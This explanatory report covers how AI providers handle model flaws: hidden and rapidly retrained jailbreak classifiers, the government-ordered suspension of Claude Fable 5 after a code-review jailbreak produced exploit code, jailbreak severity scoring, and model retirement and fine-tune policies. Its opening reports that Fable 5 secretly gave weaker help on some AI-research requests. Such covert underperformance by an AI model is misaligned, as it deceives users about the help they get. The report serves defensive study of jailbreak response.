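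Even this correction took time to reach everyone. Anthropic updated its own apps and API on 6 August and listed Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms as "to follow". A version of the help page that mentions September still listed them that way, though Anthropic may not have updated that line. API customers also have to set up rerouting themselves, and their software receives a refusal until they do.

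Anthropic had tried a faster method at launch. For some requests about building advanced AI models, Fable 5 gave deliberately less effective help without telling the user. Willison reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that the company apologised after an outcry from researchers. The day after launch, it told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly go to an Opus model from that week on. In a post relayed by frb1 in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic's developer account explained that the company had hidden the filter because users can probe a visible one for gaps, so the developer must take time to make it robust first, while a hidden one can go out quickly and aim at a narrower target. But a user who gets a bad answer from a hidden filter can't tell why or report a false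 alarm.

### Retraining a filter from a few examples

Researchers have also tried to make filter updates much faster. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) noted in *Rapid Response* that people had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of release. They reasoned that if no filter holds for long, a developer might do better by watching for new jailbreaks and blocking each one quickly.

Peng and colleagues tested this with six kinds of jailbreak and three language models, each behind a classifier that screened incoming requests. For each kind, the defender saw only a few successful examples. A language model then tried 1,000 times to imitate them, applying the same trick to other harmful requests. The researchers retrained the classifier on the examples, the imitations and harmless conversations, and then attacked again.

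After a single example of each kind, the success rate of similar attacks fell by a factor of more than 240, and that of variants the classifier had not seen fell by a factor of more than 15. Across both sorts of attack, about 12% got through when the classifier trained only on the one real example, compared with about 1.3% when it also trained on all the imitations. A simpler defence, in which a language model wrote text patterns to block, did well on familiar attacks but much worse on variants. The retrained classifier rejected only slightly more harmless requests than before, but it may have had an advantage on this test because its training included the same kind of conversations.

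Peng and colleagues measured the speed of a response in examples, not hours. They also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, so their approach still depends on detection. They suggested paying outsiders to report jailbreaks, and noted that attackers may reveal a new method by testing it on something trivial, such as getting the model to swear, before using it for something dangerous. An attacker who knows how the defence retrains itself might design around it.

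*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a way to automate some of the detection. Its filter looks for requests unlike anything in its training data, treats them as possible new attacks, and trains on them. A standard filter stopped as few as 12% of jailbreaks of an unfamiliar kind. AdaptiveGuard recognised 96% of such jailbreaks as unfamiliar, and needed a median of two updates to stop them all.

The first figures in hours from a filter in commercial use come from Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*. They describe a system at the Chinese company Sangfor that retrains a small filter whenever a new threat gets past it. A threat may be a new jailbreak or a harmful subject that the filter never learned, such as help with illegal gambling. The work on one threat goes roughly as follows:

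1. Staff confirm the threat and collect at least 30 examples, in about two hours.
2. Language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples, in five hours.
3. The system checks these and keeps mainly the ones that the current filter gets wrong or is unsure about, in three hours.
4. It trains a new filter, in six hours.

The total is 16 hours, or 24 if the filter needs a second round of training, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the whole job. Between April and June 2026, the system closed 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the remaining one, an attack in a language with little training data, and passed it to people.

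Half of the training data consists of harmless examples, to keep the filter from blocking harmless requests. In a test of role-play, Sangfor's original filter wrongly blocked 67% of harmless requests because it had learned to treat role-play itself as a warning sign. The updated filter blocked 1.7%. On gambling, the update raised the share of harmful requests caught from 43% to 99% and cut false alarms from 18% to 1.5%. The system releases a new filter only if it scores well on the new threat and loses little on the old ones. Each filter starts from the same base model, so Sangfor can discard a bad one and roll back to the previous one.

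Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard's method. It adapted to new jailbreaks, which look unusual, but not to two new kinds of misinformation, which read like ordinary text. Sangfor's own system often relies on customers to report such subjects, for instance when a bank notices requests that the filter should have stopped. The 16 hours do not include the time before anyone notices the problem or the review before release. The system also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it would miss an attack that builds up over a long conversation.

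### What quick fixes cost

False alarms are hard to avoid because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. A filter that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1.5% of harmless ones would block 99 harmful requests and about 15,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 150 blocked requests would be harmful. The filter's two rates are close to Sangfor's on its gambling test, which the company built mostly from real customer traffic. To block no more harmless requests than harmful ones, the filter would have to wrongly flag at most one harmless request in 10,000.

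These mistakes can cost users money, because Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers stop before the model has answered, including some biology requests. It does this to make coordinated attacks on the filters more expensive. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. OpenAI has also warned that its filters may affect legitimate security work while it calibrates them.

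A quick fix can also reduce the pressure to make a lasting one. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens, but the cases suggest when it is likely. Google's pause visibly removed a feature from a product it was promoting, so it had a strong reason to repair the image generator. A prompt edit leaves the product's features in place, so once the bad answers stop, a developer may see no reason to pay for retraining. With classifiers, most complaints come from people whose harmless requests are blocked, since people who get round a filter rarely report it. Those complaints push a developer to loosen its filters without making the underlying model safer.

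Whether a prompt edit or filter should be temporary depends on whether retraining could remove the flaw without also removing something useful. A developer loses nothing by training out a chatbot's tendency to praise Hitler, so a prompt edit should only be a stopgap. But the knowledge of biology that could let Fable 5 help somebody make a weapon also lets it help researchers develop medicines. Training it out would take it away from both, so a filter that tells them apart may have to stay for as long as the model is in use.

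## Suspending a model across every platform that sells it

Sometimes a developer has to take a whole model out of service because somebody has got past its filter. This happened to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on Tuesday 9 June 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong classifiers and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. By the night of Friday 12 June, Anthropic had suspended both for every customer.

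A suspension of Fable 5 had to take effect at every company that sold it, not just Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered the model on their cloud platforms, GitHub had added it to its coding assistant Copilot, and smaller companies resold access they had bought from larger ones.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon, which sells Claude models and is a major investor in Anthropic, set off the suspension. Its researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, and on Thursday evening Amazon called administration officials to share a report on it, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time on Friday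 and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no details.

Anthropic received the written order at 5:21 pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department issued the order under its power to control exports on national security grounds.

Notices from several companies show how the shutdown spread. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) copied Anthropic's status notice, with a time stamp that appears to be in UTC, and Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) copied Amazon's. APIYI (2026), a reseller that got the model through Amazon, announced its own pause. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) has a notice from Netlify, a web-hosting company whose gateway passes customers' requests to AI models.

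| Eastern time | Event | Time since the order |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the order | 0 |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic posts its status notice | 3 h 29 min |
| 9:26 pm | Amazon announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | 4 h 5 min |
| About 10 pm | Users have lost access to Fable 5, according to Axios | About 4 h 40 min |
| 10:25 pm | APIYI announces its pause | 5 h 4 min |
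| Saturday 4:25 am | Netlify reports that requests are failing | 11 h 4 min |

These timestamps show when each company told its customers, and requests may have begun to fail earlier or later. Requests through Netlify were already failing when it posted its notice. Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* (2026) confirms the wording of Amazon's notice and dates it to 12 June. In a note added to its launch post, GitHub (2026) said it had suspended Fable 5 across all Copilot products, and gave the same date without a time.

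Google and Microsoft documented the suspension less fully. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list the launch on 9 June, but the entries for the next four weeks mention neither the suspension nor the model's return. Microsoft's launch post has no note like GitHub's. The State of AI reports that Microsoft's products lost the model in the same way as Amazon's, and HubSite 365's *M365 Copilot* discusses its removal from Microsoft's office assistant, but neither gives a time. A shutdown within about four hours is therefore well documented for Anthropic and Amazon but only likely for Google and Microsoft.

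### How the shutdown passed from seller to seller

A cloud company that runs a model on its own platform has to act before the model stops there. Amazon said in its notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", which suggests that Anthropic could not do this alone. AWS had been selling Fable 5 through its Bedrock service, which customers use inside their existing AWS environment, and through Claude Platform on AWS, which gives them Anthropic's own platform. Anthropic could presumably close its own platform without Amazon, but it needed Amazon's help with Bedrock. Microsoft divides the work in a similar way. On its Foundry service, Microsoft's cloud processes the requests while Anthropic is responsible for the service guarantee, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026).

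Resellers further down the chain lose access to the model whether or not they act. Once Amazon revoked access, APIYI's requests to Bedrock failed, and APIYI could only tell its customers why and suggest other models. The speed of a shutdown therefore depends on the few companies that run the model, even when many resellers pass requests to them.

Amazon posted its notice 36 minutes after Anthropic's, much faster than the three-day delay assumed for resellers in the first section's example. At that example's rate of a million uses a day, there would be about 190,000 uses between the order and 10 pm on Friday. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and other staff spent some of that time arguing with the administration after learning that it would impose the controls, so suspending the model may itself have taken well under four hours.

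Other flaws may not get such a fast response. Amazon had reported this one, a government order left little room for discussion, and the news was public within hours. Few other products had probably come to depend on Fable 5 by that Friday, because it was only three days old. AWS was still extending access account by account, and companies using Copilot had to switch the model on before their staff could select it. Some resellers might well have wanted to see evidence first if Anthropic had asked them to withdraw a model that thousands of companies had used for a year, over a flaw that only Anthropic had seen.

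### Why everyone lost access

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order barred only foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the two models. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so the company cut off everyone.

Anthropic could not have complied with the new order just by checking where users were. According to Axios, the company already kept its most advanced models from foreign adversaries, but the order also covered a French engineer working in Chicago. An ordinary account does not record citizenship. Resellers make the problem harder, because Anthropic may know which company sent a request but not which of that company's users or employees typed it.

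An approved list like the one O'Brien and colleagues proposed would have helped only if it recorded each user's nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish nationality. This is manageable for a few hundred organisations, but the developer of a consumer product would have to collect and securely store identity documents from millions of people in case of an order that may never come.

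The order also covered Anthropic employees who were not US citizens. According to Axios, many of the company's foreign-born staff need the models for their work, so the order may have kept some of the people best placed to repair the fault from using the model. Anthropic has not said whether this slowed the repair.

### Running work and substitute models

Developers normally give customers weeks or months of notice before retiring a model, but Fable 5's customers had none. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, a page of technical documentation, describes the model as able to work on its own for several days, so some customers had probably started tasks on Wednesday or Thursday that were still running on Friday night. The State of AI reports that running sessions ended in errors and new requests went to a weaker model.

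Not every product switched models for its users. GitLab makes software that helps programmers store and manage code. Its incident ticket, *2026-06-13* (2026), reports that users who selected Fable 5 in its AI chat got an error, and that error rates stayed high across the service. The errors subsided after engineers released a fix that removed the model, but users still had to choose another one by hand. APIYI's customers received an error message showing that the software had tried Amazon three times without success. Netlify closed its incident on 15 June, about two days after opening it, although Fable 5 was still unavailable.

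All of Anthropic's other models kept running, including Claude Opus 4.8, which already answered requests that Fable 5's classifiers blocked. On Bedrock, a blocked request returns a technically successful response labeled as a refusal, while a request to a suspended model returns an error. A program that sent refusals to Opus 4.8 could therefore still crash on Friday night unless it also handled the error.

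A substitute must also be able to do the work. Opus 4.8 could answer help desk questions, but AWS had advertised Fable 5 for complex tasks that earlier models could not sustain. Customers with those tasks might have had to wait until Fable 5 returned.

### Whether the flaw justified a shutdown

The government was concerned that the jailbreak gave people access to some of Mythos 5's abilities. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none exceeded the level set by Mythos. The official said that any model at that level would have to go through the administration so that the government could strengthen its own defences first. Another source familiar with the government's thinking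 saw a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic, and said that the government would not have stepped in if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

Anthropic thought the flaw was minor. In its statement on the night of the order, it described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. A demonstration had revealed a few simple, already known vulnerabilities. The company objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow jailbreak. It argued that every developer's safeguards can be bypassed in some narrow way, so applying the same standard to others would stop nearly all new frontier model releases.

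On 30 June Anthropic disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which Anthropic's statement of 12 June had not mentioned. The company had since run the same tasks on weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among those that could find the same vulnerabilities. All the models it tested, at least eight, could produce the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest.

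Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had received Amazon's report from Anthropic, sided with Anthropic. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, because the researchers had asked only what people defending their own systems would ask. But at least five companies besides Amazon had called senior officials about the matter. Axios did not name them or say what they asked for. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

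The tests on weaker models are strong evidence that anyone could have got the results in Amazon's report from Haiku 4.5, so withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep those results from attackers. The tests are weaker evidence about what the same technique might have produced against a harder target, where Haiku 4.5 would fail and Fable 5 might not. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but reached that conclusion in full only after two weeks of work with the government and Amazon. On 12 June officials had a report of a jailbreak in what might have been the most capable hacking model on the market, so a pause of a few days to investigate would have been easy to defend.

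The order they issued is harder to defend. A jailbreak works as well for Americans as for anyone else, so a ban on foreign nationals did not match the flaw. The letter gave Anthropic no specifics about the problem, which made it harder to fix or dispute. According to a source close to the company, Anthropic had also told the government about the planned launch several times and heard no objection. The two sides had been in conflict since February, when the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because it would not allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Given that history, and with no published standard for when a jailbreak justifies a withdrawal, outsiders had little way to tell how much of the decision rested on technical grounds.

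### The new filter and a scale for jailbreaks

To fix the flaw, Anthropic trained a new classifier in close cooperation with the government. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in a very small share of cases, Fable 5 may still give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

An attacker can try more than once, though. If each attempt had a 1% chance of getting through, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

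1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Real attempts are not independent, since a wording that fails once will often fail again. Sending 100 similar requests from one account should also attract attention, and Anthropic keeps Fable 5's traffic for 30 days partly to look for such patterns. But the calculation shows why a filter needs monitoring even at 99%.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic has not published how many more. AWS's documentation already warned that Fable 5 refused "materially" more often than earlier Claude models, and coding was one of its main uses. Anthropic itself describes the behaviour the new classifier blocks as ordinary defensive work that any good model can do. If so, programmers are interrupted more often for very little added safety, and the classifier's main benefit was probably helping to get the model back on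 sale. The Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

Anthropic argued that much of the trouble came from having no agreed method for rating how serious a jailbreak is. It has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores each jailbreak on four criteria, two about what an attacker gains and two about how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm. The last column gives a rough guess at how Amazon's technique would score.

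| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak gives abilities well beyond existing tools, including weaker models | Very low, if Anthropic's tests are right |
| Breadth | One technique works for many different kinds of attack | Fairly low |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes little skill and few attempts to turn into an attack | Fairly high, since a simple request was enough |
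| Discoverability | The technique is widely known or easy to find | Fairly high, for the same reason |

Anthropic has not yet specified how to combine the scores, and the choice greatly affects the result. If each criterion runs from 1 to 5, Amazon's technique might score 1, 2, 4 and 4. A hypothetical jailbreak that unlocks everything the model can do but takes an expert weeks to find and use might score 5, 5, 1 and 2. Adding the scores gives 11 and 13, so the two look almost equally serious. Multiplying them gives 32 and 50, a wider gap. Both methods may be wrong, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is harmless however easy it is to use. It might be sensible to consider capability gain first and use the other criteria only to decide how quickly to respond.

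A jailbreak's score can also change within days. The technique becomes much easier to find once somebody posts it online, and the capability gain falls as other companies' models catch up.

For the worst jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic says it will start adding preliminary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and a programme on HackerOne where researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5. These measures should help it detect jailbreaks and decide how to respond more quickly. But the proposal does not yet give a score at which a developer should suspend a model, which was the question in dispute on 12 June.

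### Eighteen days to come back

Mythos 5 came back first, although it has fewer safeguards. On 26 June the government approved its return to a set of US organisations. Only a small group of vetted partners had used it, so the government could decide who should have it, which it could not do for the general public using Fable 5. International partners were still waiting for access at the end of the month.

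On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic announced that it would begin restoring access the next day (post reproduced in Willison, 2026). Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own apps and API on 1 July. Subscribers could at first spend up to half their weekly usage on it, but from 8 July they needed separate credits. Anthropic promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms "as quickly as possible".

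Amazon needed very little time to restore Fable 5 on Bedrock. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that an engineer at the Japanese technology company got an answer from the model at 15:50 on 1 July in Japan (2:50 am in Washington). Amazon listed the model as active in five regions, up from two at launch, but only one of the three routes the engineer tried worked. Requests through Amazon's worldwide routing failed, and a newer access point called Mantle returned an error saying the model did not exist. AWS's launch post had given customers two sample programs for calling Fable 5, one using Mantle and the other using the worldwide routing, so anyone who had built on either might have found the model still missing after its official return. This was one company's test, and its own account settings may explain one of the errors.

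A GitHub post dated 1 July, copied by traeai (2026), announced that Copilot had Fable 5 again. A post on Google Cloud's developer forum announced the arrival of another model, Claude Sonnet 5, which the release notes date to 30 June, and said that Fable 5 would be "returning soon". The exact dates for Google and Microsoft are unclear. Microsoft announced the general availability of Claude on Foundry on 29 June, when it could not offer the newest Claude model.

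Users lost Fable 5 less than five hours after the order, and it did not return for 18 days. Engineering took very little of that time, since Bedrock was serving the model again within about a day of the government's decision. Training the classifier need not have taken long either. Sangfor's system, described in the previous section, can retrain a filter against a single new threat in 16 hours, although Anthropic's filter is probably more complex and the company has not said when it was ready. Most of the 18 days were probably spent reviewing the evidence, testing the new safeguards and reaching an agreement. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded that the US government had no set process for approving frontier models, and without one, neither side could know in advance what evidence would be enough.

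A suspension can be short. Grok was posting again within about a week, and ChatGPT's users never lost service during the GPT-4o rollback because OpenAI had an earlier version it was willing to run. Fable 5 was three days old and had no earlier version to restore. In such a case, one worried official or executive may be able to stop a model, but it can return only when everyone with a say in the decision is satisfied.

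The prospect of a slow return can also delay the shutdown. A developer that expects its model back in two days loses little by suspending it while investigating a report, but one that expects to lose it for weeks has good reason to argue first. Anthropic turned down the government's requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily, and about nine hours passed between the 1 pm call and users losing access. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as the government feared, attackers could have used it during that time.

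## Pinned versions, notice periods and customer fine-tunes

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 when it was three days old, whereas businesses have had more than two years to build GPT-4o into their software. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Business customers kept it until 3 April in the custom chatbots they had built inside ChatGPT, according to an OpenAI help page. The API did not change at that point, and companies can still use it to call two dated versions of GPT-4o until 14 January 2027, eleven months after most ChatGPT users lost the model.

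### Pins and aliases

A program that uses a model through an API names the model in every request. The name "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" refers to one dated version, which does not change. The name "gpt-4o" is an alias that OpenAI can point at a different version at any time. A customer that writes the dated name into its software has pinned the version and keeps using it until the customer edits the name or OpenAI retires the version.

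Some aliases follow the newest model closely, as "chatgpt-4o-latest" did, but others lag well behind. One user's list in *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows "gpt-4o" pointing to the August 2024 version, although a newer one had come out that November. The same list includes a model from June 2025, so the alias had been out of date for at least six months. A contributor to another thread, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, presumed that OpenAI delays such changes to let early adopters find problems first. If so, customers on the alias avoid some new flaws but wait longer for repairs.

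That thread also quotes OpenAI's explanation from 2023 that it allows pinning because a new model may improve on most measures but get worse at a task the customer cares about. The API reference reproduced by Apidog warns that the same instructions could work differently in the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o. It recommends pinning a version and running evaluations on the customer's own tasks. An insurer's software might need the model to return only a claim number, and fail if a new version adds a friendly sentence. Researchers have another reason to pin. In a forum post titled *Feature Request*, users asked OpenAI for a dated version of GPT-5 whose behaviour would not change after they had published results based on it.

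### When the pinned version has the flaw

The dated GPT-4o chat models on OpenAI's retirement lists all come from 2024, so customers pinned to any of them never received the sycophantic update of April 2025, which OpenAI had to roll back.

But a pin also blocks repairs. If the flaw is in the August 2024 version and OpenAI removes it from the next one, customers on an alias get the repair once OpenAI moves the alias, while pinned customers keep the flaw. Microsoft's Foundry service has the same trade-off. Microsoft promises that a generally available model's weights are fixed and that its security patches "don't affect outputs". This helps customers whose software works, but it also means these patches can't correct a model that gives dangerous advice.

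The host can still put a new classifier or system prompt in front of a pinned version, which is probably the quickest remedy for a serious flaw. But this also changes the answers the customer pinned the version to keep stable, and a filter with many false alarms could break the customer's product as badly as a new model would.

Some customers no longer know that their software is pinned to a specific model version. *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), a post on the technology blog Digital Matters, advises owners of websites with AI features from 2024 or 2025 to search their databases as well as their code, because many plugins save the choice of model as a setting. OpenAI emails customers who are actively using a model that it plans to retire. It also publishes shutdown dates in a machine-readable form, but someone has to write the software that checks them.

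### How much notice providers give

The table compares OpenAI's and Microsoft's current retirement rules with those in AWS's *Model lifecycle*, which apply to models launched on Amazon's Bedrock service since 7 September 2026.

| Provider | Usual rule | Shorter periods | Emergency exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months' notice for generally available models | Three months for specialised variants and image models; as little as two weeks for previews | "Unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline" |
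| Microsoft | Retirement 18 months after launch, with at least 60 days' notice | 30 days' notice for previews; some models have a shorter life | "emergency retirement with shortened notice" for compliance or security issues |
| Amazon | Six months' notice for most models | 45 days for the rest | None stated, except that GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's terms |

Microsoft sets a model's retirement date at launch, so the later notice is only a reminder. Microsoft refuses all requests for extensions. Not every model gets 18 months, and in the schedule Microsoft published in June 2026, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 have only about a year.

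AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* sets different rules for older models on Amazon Bedrock. These models stay on Bedrock for at least 12 months, including at least six months of notice. After three months of notice, the model's developer may raise the price. Under both sets of rules, new customers cannot start using a model that is due to retire, and existing customers may lose access if they don't use it for 15 days. These measures reduce the number of people on an old version without breaking active customers' software. They would suit a flaw too minor to justify a suspension.

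A model can also stay in use after its shutdown date. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model, and Amazon allows private arrangements between a customer and the model's developer. A provider withdrawing a version because it is dangerous would have to refuse such deals.

### The emergency exceptions in practice

The exceptions let a provider act quickly but do not require it to. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft says in its retirement policy how serious a flaw must be to trigger an exception, or how little notice customers might get. A version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* page from August 2026 promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" in an emergency, but OpenAI had removed that sentence by November.

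Clear examples of these clauses being used are hard to find. OpenAI has given reasons such as declining use and easier model choice for its API retirements since October 2024, but not safety. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements* already contained its clause in 2024, but there seems to be no public record of a retirement under it. Fable 5 disappeared from several platforms within hours, but this was because of a government order.

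On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions would leave the API on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice instead of the promised six. Digital Matters notes that OpenAI gave no reason, and its *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) reports that the deadline still stood on 4 December. OpenAI may simply have wanted to stop running four old models. A safety concern about GPT-4o's history of flattering vulnerable users would not explain why GPT-4.1 has the same deadline.

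Amazon has also cut its notice short. In the autumn of 2026, it gave customers in several regions, including Canada and Brazil, 31 to 43 days to stop using Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, without explaining why. It had already withdrawn Claude 3 Haiku from its larger regions in September after a full six months' notice, so it was probably retiring the remaining deployments. Both cases show that providers don't always keep to their published notice periods, which is inconvenient for customers but may be useful when a flaw is serious.

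### Microsoft's upgrade settings

Microsoft lets each customer decide in advance what should happen when a version changes or ends. The choice applies to a "deployment", the customer's own running copy of a model on Microsoft's service. Microsoft's *Working with models* describes three settings for ordinary deployments:

- **Upgrade when a new default appears.** The deployment moves to the new default version within two weeks of the change.
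- **Upgrade when the current version expires.** The deployment stays on the old version until retirement and then moves automatically. Microsoft applies this setting if the customer chooses nothing.
- **Never upgrade.** The deployment stays on the old version until retirement and then stops working.

Even the first setting is slow compared with a rollback. Microsoft gives customers at least two weeks' notice before a new version becomes the default, and deployments may then take another two weeks to move to it. If Microsoft followed its normal procedure for a repaired version, some customers with automatic upgrades could still be using the flawed one four weeks after the announcement. Customers can also switch back to the previous version until Microsoft retires it, which is sensible protection against a bad upgrade but also lets them undo a repair.

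The default setting keeps the flawed version running much longer, because a customer who never looks at the settings stays on it until retirement. Its advantage is that the customer's software doesn't have to break when the version is retired. On 31 March 2026 Microsoft retired two GPT-4o versions from its Standard deployments, which run in a single region, and upgraded them to GPT-5.1. Until then, GPT-5.1 had not been available as a Standard deployment in any of the eight regions involved, so customers could test it beforehand only under other deployment types. The developers Kim found on GitHub whose code still named a retired model would have been moved to a working model under this arrangement, though perhaps not one that suited their software.

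Microsoft never automatically upgrades "provisioned" deployments, for which a customer pays to reserve computing capacity, so the customer must migrate them. The customer can have Microsoft do this in place, shifting requests to the new model over 20 to 30 minutes while the service keeps running. The customer can also create a second deployment, move its requests there, check for several minutes that none still reach the old deployment, and then delete the old one. Either way, the switch itself is quick if there is enough capacity for the new model.

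Testing takes longer. Nagvekar (2026), in *Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry*, advises customers to check how the new model behaves and whether their software still communicates with it correctly. Microsoft makes a replacement available to provisioned customers in the affected regions about 30 days before the old model retires, so they may have only that long to test it. Some customers must first find a replacement themselves. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027* counted 29 models due to retire between 7 December 2026 and the end of January 2027, and Microsoft had named a successor for only nine.

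Customers might hesitate to move from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's suggested replacement. Luna costs less for the same amount of text, but it reasons before answering by default, which Digital Matters warns can raise the total cost, slow the answers and break older plugins. OpenAI advises customers to send typical requests to both models and compare the results, but it scheduled its own testing platform to close on 30 November 2026, about six weeks before the GPT-4o deadline. Customers who kept their tests there had to move those too.

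### Why fine-tunes keep the flaw

A business with a fine-tune has more to redo than one that only pinned a version. Write w for the weights of the original base model and d for the changes that came from training on the customer's data. The fine-tune's weights are then

w + d.

If the developer corrects a flaw by changing the base model's weights, the correction doesn't reach a customer's existing fine-tuned model. Adding the same weight changes to that model might work, but this isn't guaranteed because the model was fine-tuned from the old base. Training on the customer's data may also have hidden the original flaw, left it alone or made it worse, so testing the base model doesn't establish whether the fine-tuned model is safe.

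To get the correction properly, the customer has to:

1. find a corrected base model that the provider still allows customers to fine-tune;
2. check the training data, especially if the flawed model wrote some of it;
3. train a new fine-tune;
4. test it on the business's own tasks and for the original flaw;
5. put the new model's name in its software and switch over.

OpenAI is making the first step impossible for most customers. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on 7 May 2026, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers won't be able to train new models through its self-service platform either. GPT-4o fine-tunes and their base model will stop working eight days later. Digital Matters concludes that the owners of these fine-tunes have no OpenAI base model left to retrain on, so they must either give instructions to a standard model or take their data to another provider.

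Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) found notices from 2023 on OpenAI's website in which the company promised that fine-tunes would survive the retirement of their base models. Fine-tunes now end on the same schedule as their base models. This is hard on customers who paid for the training, but it makes a withdrawal much simpler, because retiring one base model also removes every fine-tune of it that OpenAI hosts.

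Microsoft, by contrast, lets fine-tunes outlive their base model. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, reported that hundreds of customers had processed trillions of tokens (pieces of words) with fine-tunes of these models. In February the company planned to run them until 31 March 2027, but it has since extended this to 1 October 2027. Existing customers can also keep training new fine-tunes on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o until at least 1 April 2027, six months after Microsoft's last date for the base model itself. If that version has a flaw, customers could keep making new models that inherit it after nobody can use the original.

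Amazon stops new fine-tuning once it announces a model's retirement. Customers can still deploy fine-tunes they trained before the announcement, but Amazon urges them to move to another model before the base model is retired.

### One model, several end dates

The retirement date for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o depends on the type of deployment. Microsoft's lifecycle policy gives 31 March 2026, while its June schedule gives 1 October 2026. According to the accepted answer to a question on Microsoft's forum (Patel, 2026, *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*), the March date applied to Standard deployments and the October date to provisioned deployments and those that Microsoft runs across several regions.

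| GPT-4o version | OpenAI's API | Microsoft, Standard | Microsoft, other deployments | Fine-tunes at Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 31 March 2026 | 1 October 2026 | None listed |
| August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 31 March 2026 | 1 October 2026 | 1 October 2027 |
| November 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 1 October 2026 | 1 October 2026 | None listed |

OpenAI retired the alias "chatgpt-4o-latest" on 17 February 2026, four days after removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. By contrast, a business that fine-tuned the August 2024 version of GPT-4o through Microsoft can keep using its fine-tune for more than three years after the version's date.

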